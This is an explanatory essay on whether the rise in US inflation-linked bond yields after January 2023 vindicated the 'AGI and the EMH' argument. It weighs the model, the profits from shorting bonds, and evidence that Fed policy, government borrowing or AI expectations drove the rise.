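# Did the rise in real yields in 2023 vindicate "AGI and the EMH"?

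## What did "AGI and the EMH" claim, and what would count as vindication?

A real interest rate is the return on a loan or bond after inflation. If a bond pays 4% a year while prices rise by 2.5%, the lender's purchasing power grows by about 1.5% a year. The long-term real rate depends on future inflation, so investors could not observe it directly in a market before inflation-linked bonds existed. The United States Treasury has issued such bonds, called Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS), since 1997. Their payments rise with consumer prices, so their yield is a market measure of the real rate. The measure is imperfect because TIPS are harder to trade than ordinary Treasury bonds and investors want extra yield for holding any long bond.

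*AGI and the EMH*, an essay by Halperin, Mazlish and Chow, uses real interest rates to infer what investors believe about artificial intelligence. It appeared on 10 January 2023 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where AI's arrival is a common topic. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that performs at or above human level on all tasks. EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the claim that prices already reflect public information, so nobody should expect to beat the market systematically. The essay argues that if AGI were near and investors knew it, long-term real rates would be high. Since rates were low, either investors did not expect AGI soon or they were badly mispricing some of the world's most heavily traded assets.

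The economist Tyler Cowen reprinted the essay's summary that month in *Do markets expect unaligned AGI risk?*, a post on his blog Marginal Revolution. In September Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, gave the essay a $50,000 first prize in a contest for challenges to its own views. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, cautioned that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries. By November Chow (then at Stanford), Halperin (MIT) and Mazlish (Oxford) had turned the essay into an academic paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023).

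### Why growth and extinction push the same way

The AI in question is "transformative" AI, which changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish considered two versions of it. Aligned AI pursues goals that match human values, and they modelled it as economic growth of 30% a year. Unaligned AI does not, and they modelled it as human extinction. To get from either one to a bond yield they used the Ramsey rule, a standard result in macroeconomics:

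r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate over some horizon and g is expected growth over the same horizon. The term ρ is time discounting, which is how much less people value the future than the present and includes the risk that they will not live to see it. The term σ measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption to being poor one year and rich the next.

If σ = 1 and ρ = 1% a year, the real rate is 1% + 2% = 3% when growth is 2%, and 31% when growth is 30%. People who expect to be far richer soon have little reason to save now and good reason to borrow, so fewer people lend and real rates rise. The exact rate depends on σ, and economists disagree about its value. The academic version uses σ for the inverse quantity and gives a usual range of 0.2 to 2, which is 0.5 to 5 in the essay's notation. Even at 0.5, growth of 30% would mean a real rate of 16%.

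Extinction risk raises real rates through ρ, the rate of time preference. Chow and colleagues asked the reader to imagine believing that humanity has a 50% chance of dying out next year, with income otherwise unchanged. At a real rate of zero, a $10 loan then costs only $5 in expectation, because half the time nobody is left to repay it. Someone who believed this should want to keep borrowing until the rate reached 100%, when a $10 loan would mean repaying $20 if humanity survived, or $10 in expectation. If everyone believed this, hardly anyone would lend at the old rate.

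The reason to look at bonds rather than the stock market is that the prospect of either extinction or rapid growth raises interest rates. Extinction would make shares worthless, while rapid growth may lift profits, so share prices could stay flat even if investors saw a high chance of each. Rapid growth might even lower share prices, because it also raises the rate at which investors discount future profits.

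To check whether the rule holds outside theory, Chow and colleagues first plotted yields on inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada against later growth. Higher real rates tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. They acknowledged that the periods overlap, the four economies move together, and a correlation does not establish a cause. Extinction has no historical record to test, so they used evidence on how individuals respond to changes in their own life expectancy. When a new AIDS therapy raised life expectancy in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These findings support the idea that a shorter expected life reduces investment in the future, but they do not show how much a threat to everybody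 would move the bond market.

### The model and its numbers

The simple form of the Ramsey rule above assumes that everyone knows the future. Chow and colleagues therefore built a model in which transformative AI has some chance of arriving each year. They based the chances on a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had estimated when computing power would match that of the human brain. Her 2022 update put the median arrival date at 2040. They smoothed her forecast into a 2% chance each year until 2030, 3% through 2036 and 4% through 2052. When the AI arrives, it has a 15% chance of being unaligned, an estimate from the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund. If it is aligned, growth jumps to 30%. Until AI arrives, the economy grows by 1.8% a year, and ρ and σ keep their values from the example.

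With no prospect of AI, the model gives a real rate of 2.8% at every horizon, the sum of 1% and 1.8%. With Cotra's timelines, the 30-year rate is 5.9%, about three percentage points higher. The table shows the results for other timelines and the average yearly chance of AI arriving that each implies from 2023 on.

| Chance of transformative AI | Average chance per year | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
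|---|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5% | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1% | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 (Cotra) | 2.9% | about 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.7% | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 12.9% | 13.0 points |

The last two columns nearly match because either kind of AI would take away most of a 30-year bond's value to its holder, much as a default would. If unaligned AI arrives before the bond pays out, the holder will be dead by then. If aligned AI arrives first, the holder will probably be so rich that the payment hardly matters. Investors who see a 3% chance each year of one or the other will therefore want roughly three percentage points of extra yield. For the same reason, the odds of misalignment barely matter in the model. Raising them from 0% to 100% moves the predicted rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

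In this model, if AI caused all of a one-percentage-point rise in the 30-year real yield, investors would have raised their estimate of the yearly chance of transformative AI by about one percentage point.

The 30-year real rate in the United States ended 2022 at 1.6%. It had averaged 0.7% over the year and had been below zero as late as March. Britain had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond in autumn 2021 at a real yield of −2.4%. No real rate in the essay's data on inflation-linked bonds had ever passed 5%.

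So the observed 1.6% was below even the model's figure for a world without AI. Chow and colleagues attributed this to the model's simplicity (it leaves out, for example, much of what people save as a precaution) and asked readers to look at the gap between 5.9% and 2.8% instead of the levels. That is fair, but a model that misses the level by more than a point can't be used to tell from the level whether investors gave AI a 10% chance by 2043 or none. It can only rule out high probabilities. The essay's subtitle says that markets expect neither kind of AI in the next 30 years, but its firmest conclusion was narrower, that investors put very low odds on transformative AI within about ten years. Halperin, by then at the University of Virginia, made a similar distinction in a March 2026 interview, Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026).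 He said that growth of 30%, or even 10%, would certainly show in interest rates, whereas growth of 5% would be hard to detect in them.

Chow and colleagues concluded from the low rate that one of two things was true. Either investors were right that transformative AI was a long way off, and people with short timelines should lengthen them, or investors were wrong and bonds were mispriced, so anyone who knew better could borrow cheaply or profit by betting that real rates would rise. They thought the first more likely. They started by assuming that markets are efficient, and thought that forecasters should "probably" move towards the market's view.

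The 30-year real rate had risen by two percentage points during 2022, from −0.4% to 1.6%, which is two thirds of the rise that the model predicts under Cotra's timelines. Chow and colleagues allowed that investors might have begun to expect AI, but thought it much more plausible that high inflation, Russia's war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy had together raised short-term real rates and the risk premium on long-term ones. This was surely sensible, and anyone who agrees that the 2022 rise had little to do with AI needs a specific reason to attribute a rise in 2023 to it.

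### Three claims that a later rise might bear on

Real yields rose in 2023 and rose again, to higher levels, in 2026. "AGI and the EMH" does not forecast either rise. Its argument is conditional throughout, and on the reading its authors favoured, bond prices in January 2023 were the best available guess and were as likely to fall as to rise. "Vindication" can therefore mean at least three things, and a rise in yields bears on each differently.

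Vindication can mean that the mechanism is real: when investors come to expect transformative AI, long-term real rates go up. A rise in yields supports this only if investors' expectations of AI changed over the same period and that change moved yields. A rise with some other cause neither supports the claim nor counts against it. The claim would be weakened if investors plainly came to expect transformative AI and real yields did not change. The direction of the effect is also disputed. In a model by Caleb Maresca of New York University, growth goes from 2% to 11% and the risk-free rate falls to near zero (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, 2026).

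Vindication can also mean that Halperin, Mazlish and Chow were right that investors in January 2023 did not expect transformative AI soon. No later price can make this claim false, because it concerns only what investors believed at that time. If AI drove the later rise in yields, investors changed their minds after January, which is consistent with the claim. If something else drove the rise, that doesn't count against the claim either. To overturn it, a critic would have to dispute the link between expectations of AI and real yields, or show that the 1.6% yield already included a sizeable allowance for AI, offset by some other force such as the savings of an ageing population.

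The remaining sense of vindication is financial. If investors were underestimating AI, a bet on higher real rates would pay off once they realized it. A profit on that bet wouldn't show that AI was the cause, though the people who made it may feel vindicated, because a bet against bonds pays the same whether yields rise because of AI, central bank policy or more government borrowing.

A rise in real yields also doesn't show that the earlier price was a mistake, even if AI was the whole cause. The EMH allows large price changes as long as news causes them. Suppose that investors in January 2023 gave transformative AI a 10% chance by 2043, which was reasonable on the evidence they had. Over the following year, AI systems improved faster than anyone had good grounds to expect, and investors doubled their estimate to 20%. In the model, the 30-year real rate would rise by 0.6 points. Someone who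 had bet against bonds would make money, even though investors had made no mistake in January.

To show that investors had made a mistake, one would have to argue that information already public in January 2023 justified a higher yield, and that yields later rose because investors caught up with that information, not because of anything new. That requires a theory of what the yield should have been. Chow and colleagues acknowledged this difficulty, which the economist Eugene Fama described in 1970 as the joint hypothesis problem. Any test of whether a price was right also tests the model used to calculate the right price. If yields look too low by the Ramsey rule, the market may have been inefficient, or the Ramsey rule may be a poor guide to yields.

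## How far did real yields rise, and did betting on it pay?

More than half of the rise in real yields since January 2022 had already happened when the essay appeared. Tipswatch's *2022 in review* (2022), a summary on a website for TIPS investors, shows the 10-year TIPS yield rising from −0.97% at the start of 2022 to 1.56% on 29 December, more than the two-point rise in the 30-year yield. The 30-year yield was lower in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 than it had been in October. In the Federal Reserve data behind FRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity*, it averaged 1.71% in October and 1.40% in December, and it did not pass October's level again until August 2023.

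The 30-year real yield then climbed fast, from an average of 1.69% in July 2023 to 2.48% in October. Its daily peak that autumn was 2.56%, which GuruFocus' *30-year Treasury Inflation-Indexed Security, Constant Maturity* (2024) still listed as the record in April 2024. The 10-year real yield briefly touched 2.52%, according to Tipswatch's *2023* (2023). Both then fell, opening 2024 at 1.91% for 30 years and 1.74% for 10, according to Convextrade's *30Y Real Yield (TIPS) in 2024* and *10Y Real Yield (TIPS) in 2024*. By then the 30-year yield had lost about 70% of its rise since the end of 2022, and the 10-year yield about 80%. Measured by monthly averages, which smooth out the extremes, the reversal was closer to half. The Federal Reserve's *The Treasury Tantrum of 2023* (2024), a staff note on ordinary 10-year Treasuries, dates the peak in their yield to 19 October and the trough to 28 December,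 and finds that the size of both the rise and the fall was highly unusual.

Over the next two years the 30-year yield rose slightly above its 2023 peak and began 2026 at 2.63%, while the 10-year yield began that year at only 1.94%. Both fell to a low on 27 February and then rose for most of the year. The 30-year yield reached 3.03% on 31 July (Federal Reserve, *H.15 Selected Interest Rates*, 2026). On 20 August the Treasury auctioned 30-year TIPS at 2.973%, the highest yield for that term since October 2001 (Enna, *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%*, 2026). The 10-year yield approached these levels only in November, when it rose from 2.63% on the 6th to 2.91% a week later (Treasury figures quoted in EconoTimes, *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin*, 2026). It was 2.95% on 3 December (Lange, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*,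 2026). Its highest monthly average between 2003 and 2024 was 2.89%, in November 2008, during the financial crisis.

| Date | 10-year TIPS yield | 30-year TIPS yield |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2022 | −0.97% | −0.36% |
| 29 December 2022 | 1.56% | 1.63% |
| Peak, October 2023 | 2.52% | 2.56% |
| Start of 2024 | 1.74% | 1.91% |
| Start of 2026 | 1.94% | 2.63% |
| 27 February 2026 | 1.72% | 2.43% |
| 31 July 2026 | 2.47% | 3.03% |
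| 3 December 2026 | 2.95% | about 3.3% (estimate) |

The last figure is an extrapolation. Between January and early August, the 30-year yield rose about 0.7 points for each point the 10-year yield rose. If that ratio has held since, the 30-year yield would be roughly 3.3%.

The economist Menzie Chinn compared ordinary and inflation-linked 10-year yields since late February and concluded that most of the 2026 rise was in real rates rather than expected inflation (*Is It Real?*, 2026).

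### The rise against the model

Suppose that AI, and nothing else, moved the 30-year yield after the end of 2022. The model then turns each rise into a probability. In late March 2026 the yield stood at around 2.75%, which is 1.1 points above its starting level and matches a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043. That happens to be the median forecast of the FTX Future Fund at the time of the essay. The October 2023 peak, 0.9 points up, matches about 17%, and the level at the start of 2024 matches 5% or 6%. The yield at the end of July 2026 gives about 25%, and 3.3% in December would give a little under 30%. (For the 2026 yields the window runs from 2026, so "by 2043" should really be "within about 20 years".)

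Real yields have risen much less than short timelines would imply. An even chance of transformative AI within ten years should raise them by 6.5 percentage points, but the 30-year yield has risen by less than two. Until 2026, the 10-year yield fit short timelines even less well. If investors had come to expect transformative AI by the mid-2030s, they should have wanted more for lending over ten years as well as over thirty. But between the end of 2022 and the start of 2026, the 30-year yield rose by a full point and the 10-year yield by only 0.4. In 2026 the 10-year yield rose more, by a point, while the 30-year yield rose by perhaps 0.7.

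Anything else that raised yields would leave less of the rise for AI to explain, so these probabilities are upper bounds as long as nothing was holding yields down. In the week of the August auction, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent doubled the government's buybacks of long-term bonds, and Enna reports that 30-year yields briefly fell by about 9 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), a small drop. But if an ageing population's savings or some other slow force had lowered the 30-year yield by half a percentage point since 2022, the observed rise of 1.4 points could conceal an AI effect of 1.9 points, and the matching probability would be about 30% instead of 25%.

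The bound also depends on how much yields respond to beliefs about transformative AI in the model. If the true response is only half as large, the same rise in yields implies roughly double the yearly chance. All of these figures are increases over whatever chance investors gave transformative AI in January 2023.

### The trade

Chow and colleagues suggested that anyone who believed in short timelines should sell long-term government bonds short. A short seller borrows a bond, sells it, and later buys one back to return to the lender, profiting if the price has fallen. Bond prices fall when yields rise, and a bond's duration is roughly the percentage its price falls for each percentage-point rise in yield.

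For ordinary investors, "AGI and the EMH" suggested shorting LTPZ, an exchange-traded fund that holds long-term TIPS and had a duration of 20 years. A three-point rise in real yields, which Cotra's timelines imply, would cut its price by 20 × 3 = 60%. People who did not want to short anything could buy TBF, a fund that bets against ordinary Treasuries with more than 20 years to maturity, or TBT and TTT, which double and triple that bet. With a duration of 18 years, TTT would return 18 × 3 × 3 = 162% if yields rose three points. The paper estimated that about $1 trillion was at stake across the whole Treasury market. It also noted that Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, had written publicly that he was short 30-year bonds.

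"AGI and the EMH" acknowledges that its 60% and 162% figures are rough. Estimates based on duration are accurate for small changes in yield but overstate the loss from large increases. A bond that makes a single payment in 20 years loses 44% when its yield rises from 1.6% to 4.6%, rather than the 60% that duration implies. TTT triples each day's move rather than the move over several years, so its return tends to fall short of triple in a choppy market.

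A short position also costs money to hold. The seller owes the lender every coupon, and with TIPS the principal to be returned grows with consumer prices. For example, the Treasury first sold the bond in Enna's report in February 2026 at a real yield of 2.473%, or about $98 per $100 of principal. By August the price had dropped to $88.32, but the principal had grown by 3% with inflation, so buying the bond back would have cost $91.01. Inflation had cut the short seller's gain by more than a quarter.

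The table shows a short sale of $100 of a new 30-year TIPS in January 2023, at the 1.6% yield that the essay quoted. That yield is realistic, since the Treasury sold such bonds at 1.55% five weeks later (Tipswatch, *30-year TIPS auction gets a real yield of 1.55%*, 2023). The seller earns interest on the cash from the sale at roughly the Federal Reserve's policy rate, which was about 5% in 2023 and 2024, a little over 4% in 2025 and about 3.6% in 2026. Consumer prices rose by about 13% over the whole period.

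| Gain or cost per $100 sold short | October 2023 peak | End of 2023 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in price, before inflation | +$19.6 | +$6.9 | +$29.4 |
| Inflation added to the principal owed | −$2.3 | −$3.1 | −$9.2 |
| Coupons owed | −$1.3 | −$1.6 | −$6.6 |
| Interest on the cash | +$3.9 | +$5.0 | +$18.5 |
| Profit | about $20 | about $7 | about $32 |

The last column depends on the estimated 3.3% yield and could be off by two or three dollars. LTPZ has a duration of 20 years, compared with about 24 for a new 30-year bond, so its price would have moved about a sixth less. Someone who sold later in January, a month when the yield averaged 1.42%, would have made about $4 more.

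The bet made a modest profit. A profit of $32 over almost four years is around 7% a year, and more than half of it is interest on the cash. Small investors often receive little or none of that interest, and they also pay a fee to borrow the shares. Without the interest, the three profits shrink to about $16, $2 and $14.

The return depended heavily on timing. A trader who closed the position in October 2023 did well, while one who opened it then because yields had risen would have lost about 16% by the end of December. Chow and colleagues had warned that the market may move against the trade for a while, and that a trader who cannot keep the position open takes the loss even if the thesis is right. They also mentioned the risk that unaligned AI could arrive overnight, in which case yields would have no time to rise and nobody would be alive to collect a profit.

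Funds that bet against ordinary Treasuries did less well in 2023. The 30-year nominal yield began the year at about 4%, reached 5.09% on 20 October (Nash, 2023, *Treasury Yields Snapshot*), and ended the year near 4% again, which erased almost all of the funds' price gain. These funds are also a less exact way to bet on the essay's argument, because nominal yields include expected inflation, which the essay makes no prediction about.

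### The chip-maker alternative

Chow and colleagues argued in a separate appendix against inferring AI forecasts from share prices. A commenter on the appendix agreed with most of their reasons but still thought semiconductor shares were the better indicator and the better investment. The commenter argued that chip-makers should outperform other companies whatever happened to shares in general, because most of the important ones are publicly listed, new rivals have trouble displacing them, and they gain whenever people expect to need more computing power. The commenter had said so publicly before, and reported that shares in Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, had since risen about 161% in less than a year. Yields would have had to rise three percentage points for TTT to match that.

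Nvidia's shares more than tripled during 2023, while the bond trade made about 7%. Part of this gap reflects hindsight, because Nvidia was the big winner among chip-makers and a basket of them would have returned less. Shares also carry risks that a bet against government bonds does not. Still, somebody who expected AI to become important and wanted to profit from it had a much better choice than shorting Treasuries.

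However, the two bets pay off under different conditions. Nvidia can prosper from heavy corporate spending on AI even if the economy keeps growing at 2%. Its shares would be useless as a bet on extinction, whereas the short should pay if investors come to fear extinction and have time to act on it. By the end of 2023, Nvidia's shares had soared and the 30-year real yield was 1.9%. That is what one would expect if investors foresaw a large and profitable AI industry but not economic growth anywhere near 30%.

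### What a profit leaves open

The short seller's profit is weak evidence about AI, mainly because the same trade did even better in the year before the essay. A 30-year TIPS sold short at the start of 2022, at a yield of −0.36%, would have lost about 40% of its price before inflation by December. That is more than the 2023 trade has made in almost four years. Someone who made the trade in January 2022 because of AI would have made a lot of money that year, even though AI probably had little to do with the rise in real yields, even by Chow and colleagues' account.

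If the gains up to October 2023 count as evidence that investors were starting to take AI seriously, the losses of the next ten weeks should count as evidence that they had stopped. It is hard to think of anything in those weeks that made transformative AI look so much further away. The profits of 2026 are also hard to attribute to AI, because yields jumped after the war between the United States and Iran began, as a chart in Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* shows.

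## Was it the Fed, government borrowing or AI?

Basil Halperin does not think AI was the main cause of the rise in real yields. In the Mercatus Center interview of March 2026, he said that long-term rates had risen three to four percentage points since the depths of the pandemic, "probably because of monetary policy", meaning the fight against inflation. He thought AI was probably adding to rates already, but by less, because technology companies were borrowing heavily to build data centres (he mentioned a Meta bond of about $27 billion). In his view, bond prices still ruled out explosive growth any time soon.

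Halperin had said much the same in September 2025, in the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)*. He said the rise was "probably not because of AI" and pointed to central banks. He told the host there was no definitive way to tell, but suggested checking whether shares in companies such as Nvidia had also risen, or asking investors and bank analysts what growth they expected. Chip shares had risen sharply, while the average 10-year growth forecast of banks and consultancies had hardly changed. He was wary of relying on such surveys, because a bond's price depends on the investors on the verge of buying or selling, who may know more than the average analyst.

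Even people who expected the bet on higher rates to succeed were still waiting. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose debates with Halperin inspired the essay, runs an AI-focused hedge fund with about $1.5 billion. According to Halperin, Aschenbrenner had cited the essay and expected rates to rise eventually, once bond traders took notice. Tyler Cowen at first doubted that AI would raise real rates. In Marginal Revolution's *How will artificial intelligence affect real interest rates?* (2023), he argued that owners of capital capture little of the gain from truly fundamental inventions, and that real returns had drifted down for centuries despite bursts of productivity. By March 2024, in Advisor Perspectives' *AI Could Have a Surprising Effect on Interest Rates* (2024), he expected AI to raise real rates by increasing the demand for investment faster than the supply of savings. Neither piece attributes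 the 2023 rise to AI.

Outright claims that AI caused the rise are rare, and the clearest comes from a mailing list. Clark (2023), in *AI and interest rates*, noted on 2 October that long-term rates were climbing even though bond prices implied that inflation was under control. "I think the difference is AI", he wrote. He argued that investors expected a dollar to matter much less to them in ten years, so they wanted a lot of interest to lend one now. This is the essay's growth argument. But stable expected inflation shows only that real yields were rising, and the Fed or the Treasury could equally have caused that.

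### What each cause should look like

The Federal Reserve affects long-term yields in two ways. First, when it raises the overnight interest rate, investors expect higher short-term rates for the next few years. Two-year yields usually react more than 30-year yields, because investors expect the Fed to reverse course eventually. Second, when the Fed shrinks its large stock of bonds, a policy called quantitative tightening, private investors have to hold more long bonds. They then ask for a larger term premium, which is the extra yield for holding a long bond instead of a series of short ones.

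Larger deficits affect yields in a similar way, because private investors end up holding both the new bonds the Treasury sells and the bonds the Fed no longer wants. This makes the two causes hard to separate. Government borrowing may also raise real rates permanently by absorbing savings, in which case investors would expect higher short-term real rates even in the distant future.

If the essay is right, AI should raise those distant expectations, since investors would foresee high short-term real rates in the years when they thought transformative AI might arrive. The prospect of an AI boom should, if anything, reduce the term premium, because long bonds would lose value just when their owners were becoming rich and could easily bear the loss. A rise in yields that comes from the term premium therefore points more to the Fed or the Treasury than to AI.

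Growth figures over a year or two don't help much to tell the causes apart. Chow and colleagues pointed out in the academic version that high real rates slow growth over a business cycle, while high growth raises real rates over decades.

### The 2023 surge

Expected inflation explains little of the surge in yields between July and October 2023. Lavorgna (2023), in *Supply Is Not Pushing 10-year Notes Higher*, put the rise in the ordinary 10-year yield at 1.08 percentage points, from 3.84% to 4.92%. Breakeven inflation, the gap between the ordinary and the TIPS yield, rose from 2.23% to 2.46%, which accounts for about a fifth of that rise and leaves roughly 0.85 points for real yields. Perli (2023), who manages the Fed's bond portfolio, reached the same conclusion in *Disentangling Messages from the Treasury Market*. He also reported that longer-run inflation expectations were steady and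 that the term premium accounted for most of the rise on average across four models.

The Federal Reserve staff note on the episode, by Anthony Diercks and Dev Asnani, splits the change in the ordinary 10-year yield into expected short-term rates and the term premium. It uses four models and a survey of professional forecasters, and covers the rise from 26 July to 19 October and the fall from then to the end of the year separately.

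| Method (changes in percentage points) | Rise: expected rates | Rise: term premium | Fall: expected rates | Fall: term premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yields since 1961 | +0.01 | +1.16 | −0.34 | −0.80 |
| Yields since 1987 | +0.14 | +1.03 | −0.52 | −0.63 |
| Yields and surveys | +0.44 | +0.69 | −0.42 | −0.64 |
| Regression of surveys on yields | +0.53 | +0.64 | −0.63 | −0.51 |
| Survey taken directly | +0.09 | +1.08 | +0.25 | −1.39 |

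The term premium accounts for between 55% and 99% of the rise, depending on the row. Diercks and Asnani blamed quantitative tightening, heavier Treasury borrowing and uncertainty about the economy. Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, gave similar reasons, including deficits and the Fed's own bond policy, according to FA Magazine's *Dark Matter Bond Metric Mesmerizes Wall Street and Washington*. Lavorgna disagreed about supply and blamed sales by foreign investors, above all in Asia. Yields fell again amid news of softer inflation and of the Treasury's plan to sell fewer long bonds than investors had expected. None of these explanations involves AI.

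These decompositions estimate what investors expect from how interest rates behaved in past decades, none of which included transformative AI. If investors suddenly came to expect short-term rates of 10% in the 2030s, the models would probably misattribute much of the change to the term premium. The direct survey avoids this problem and shows almost no change in expected rates during the surge, but forecasters are slow to update. Federal Reserve staff found that the forecasters' expectations rose another 0.24 percentage points between October and December, while yields were already falling. Still, in October the same forecasters thought the 10-year yield would drop below 4% by the end of 2024 and settle near 3.5%, which they would be unlikely to predict if they expected explosive economic growth.

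Gómez-Cram, Kung and Lustig (2024), in *Government Debt in Mature Economies*, argue that government borrowing pushed up yields over a longer period. They identified days with news of large deficits, using Bloomberg news stories and the Congressional Budget Office's cost estimates for bills. They dropped days with Fed meetings or major economic releases, which left 79. Increases in Treasury yields were concentrated on these days. From February 2020 to October 2023, fiscal news added about half a percentage point to the 10-year TIPS yield, roughly a fifth of its total rise.

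In their explanation, the government spent heavily during the pandemic without any prospect of higher taxes to pay for it, so bondholders bore the cost. The Fed's bond purchases delayed the adjustment, and real rates rose mostly after those purchases ended in March 2022. By October 2023 long-term Treasuries no longer traded at a premium to the safest corporate bonds. This counts against AI as the main cause, because investors who expected explosive growth or extinction should have wanted a higher return from companies as well as from the government. However, the half-point can't all be attributed to 2023, because the period it covers includes almost three years before the essay appeared.

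### Yields around the news

*Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) is the most direct attempt to compare the three explanations. It is an event study, which measures how prices move in a short window around a piece of news. The study examines the natural rate, or r*, the short-term real rate expected once temporary shocks have passed. It estimates r* every day with four models based on TIPS prices. Each model calculates the average short-term real rate that investors expect five to ten years ahead, after removing the term premium, and two also adjust for how hard TIPS are to trade. This measure tests the essay better than the raw yield does, because the effect of AI should appear in distant expected rates.

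Christensen and Rudebusch then listed 52 fiscal events between January 2020 and September 2025, including cost estimates, budget votes and political surprises such as the Georgia Senate runoff of January 2021. They also listed 26 AI events, from the launch of ChatGPT to that of Claude Sonnet 4.5, following the method of Andrews and Farboodi (2025), who had found that yields fall around major model releases. For each fiscal event, AI event and Fed meeting, they measured the change in r* from the day before to the day after, then added up the changes within each group. The table shows the totals in basis points, counted from the low that each estimate reached in 2020 or 2021.

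| Model | Total rise | Fiscal windows | AI windows | Fed windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIPS and ordinary Treasuries | 96 | +17 | −27 | −31 |
| Same, with surveys and trading adjustment | 147 | +34 | −35 | −39 |
| TIPS only | 123 | +18 | −26 | −16 |
| TIPS only, with trading adjustment | 100 | +21 | −23 | −6 |
| Average | 116 | +23 | −28 | −23 |

Fiscal news explains about a fifth of the rise, though this estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and r* fell around AI releases and Fed meetings. The changes in the windows around all three kinds of event add up to a fall of 28 basis points, so r* must have risen by about 1.4 percentage points on other days (the figure is approximate because some windows overlap). Christensen and Rudebusch call this a puzzle. The two favourite explanations, debt and AI, leave most of the rise unexplained, and slow forces such as an ageing population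 should still be pushing r* down.

They included Fed meetings because the economist Sebastian Hillenbrand had found that most of the fall in long-term yields between 1989 and 2021 occurred in three-day windows around these meetings. He interpreted this as a sign that investors look to the Fed for guidance about the long run. If so, investors might also wait for a meeting before acting on what they have learned about AI or deficits, and yields would move then instead of on the day of the news. The pattern broke down after 2020, so this possibility can't be used to defend either the AI or the deficit explanation.

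The result is less damaging to Halperin's monetary explanation than it first looks. He was talking about yields, whereas r* leaves out the term premium and the temporary effects of tight policy, the two main ways the Fed raises yields. Investors also tend to anticipate the Fed's decisions. If a bad inflation report convinces them that a rate rise is coming, yields rise that day and may stay the same or even fall when the Fed meets. Still, temporary monetary tightening should not produce a rise of more than a point in r*.

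The event lists also have gaps. They include no fiscal or AI events between 12 July and 2 November 2023, the most important months of the year, so the study can't show whether either kind of news caused that autumn's surge. The fiscal list also leaves out the Treasury's regular announcements of how much it plans to borrow, although the Fed's staff thought heavier borrowing contributed to the surge.

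Other news can also move yields during the event windows. The window for GPT-4 covers 13 to 15 March 2023, the first three trading days after Silicon Valley Bank failed, when frightened investors were buying Treasuries. xAI released its first Grok model on 3 November 2023, the day of a weak American jobs report, so the fall in yields that day is not good evidence of Grok's effect. Christensen and Rudebusch report that the declines around AI events are spread fairly evenly across the events, which makes it unlikely that one or two coincidences produced them all. But 26 events is a small sample, and of the four declines in r*, one is significant at the 5% level, two only at the 10% level and one at neither.

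A deeper problem with looking at release days is that people may change their minds about AI at other times. Christensen and Rudebusch suggest that beliefs may spread through company earnings calls, rumours and gradual adoption. If investors grew steadily more optimistic for months before a release, and the new model was then slightly less impressive than they had hoped, yields would fall in the window even though investors had become more optimistic over the year. Gradual changes in beliefs about AI could therefore explain some of the remaining 1.4 points, but so could something else. Christensen and Rudebusch look to global causes, because r* has risen in many countries. For instance, trade and finance have become more fragmented, and Asian exporters and oil producers may want to hold fewer Western assets.

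Government borrowing probably matters more for yields than for r*. In the fiscal windows, the ordinary 10-year yield rose by a total of 65 basis points, almost three times as much as r*. Projected federal debt rose by about 20% of GDP over the period, so the yield rose by roughly 3 basis points for each extra percentage point of debt, in line with earlier research. The 10-year TIPS yield rose by only about 26 basis points, half of what Gómez-Cram and colleagues found over a shorter period with their own list of dates. The estimate evidently depends a good deal on which days count as fiscal news.

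### The dispute over 2026

Tight monetary policy explains high real yields less well in 2026 than in 2023. The Fed's policy rate is well below its 2023 level, yet long-term real yields are higher. Halperin's remark about monetary policy also dates from March, before most of the year's rise. The main remaining explanations are deficits and AI, along with the war with Iran.

AI companies had sold almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, which is a lot for one industry but only about 0.7% of American GDP. The federal deficit, by comparison, was about $1.8 trillion in fiscal 2025. If corporate debt affected yields as much as federal debt does in Christensen and Rudebusch's figures, these sales would add around 2 basis points. Yields would rise by half a percentage point only if investors expected AI companies to take on extra debt of about 17% of GDP, or more than $5 trillion. The comparison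 is rough, and it leaves out the cash that these companies spend on data centres instead of lending it or paying it to shareholders. Even so, bond sales so far look too small to explain much of the rise.

Borrowing to build data centres would in any case be poor evidence for the essay. Data centres need steel, chips and electricity now, and companies competing for savings to pay for them push up interest rates whether or not AI proves transformative, just as a railway boom would. In the essay's argument, real rates rise because people save less when they expect AI to make them rich or kill them. Someone who lends to Meta for 30 years at an ordinary interest rate presumably expects neither. The investment boom's effect on rates would also fade if the boom ended in disappointment, whereas the belief that transformative AI was near should keep real yields high for as long as people held it.

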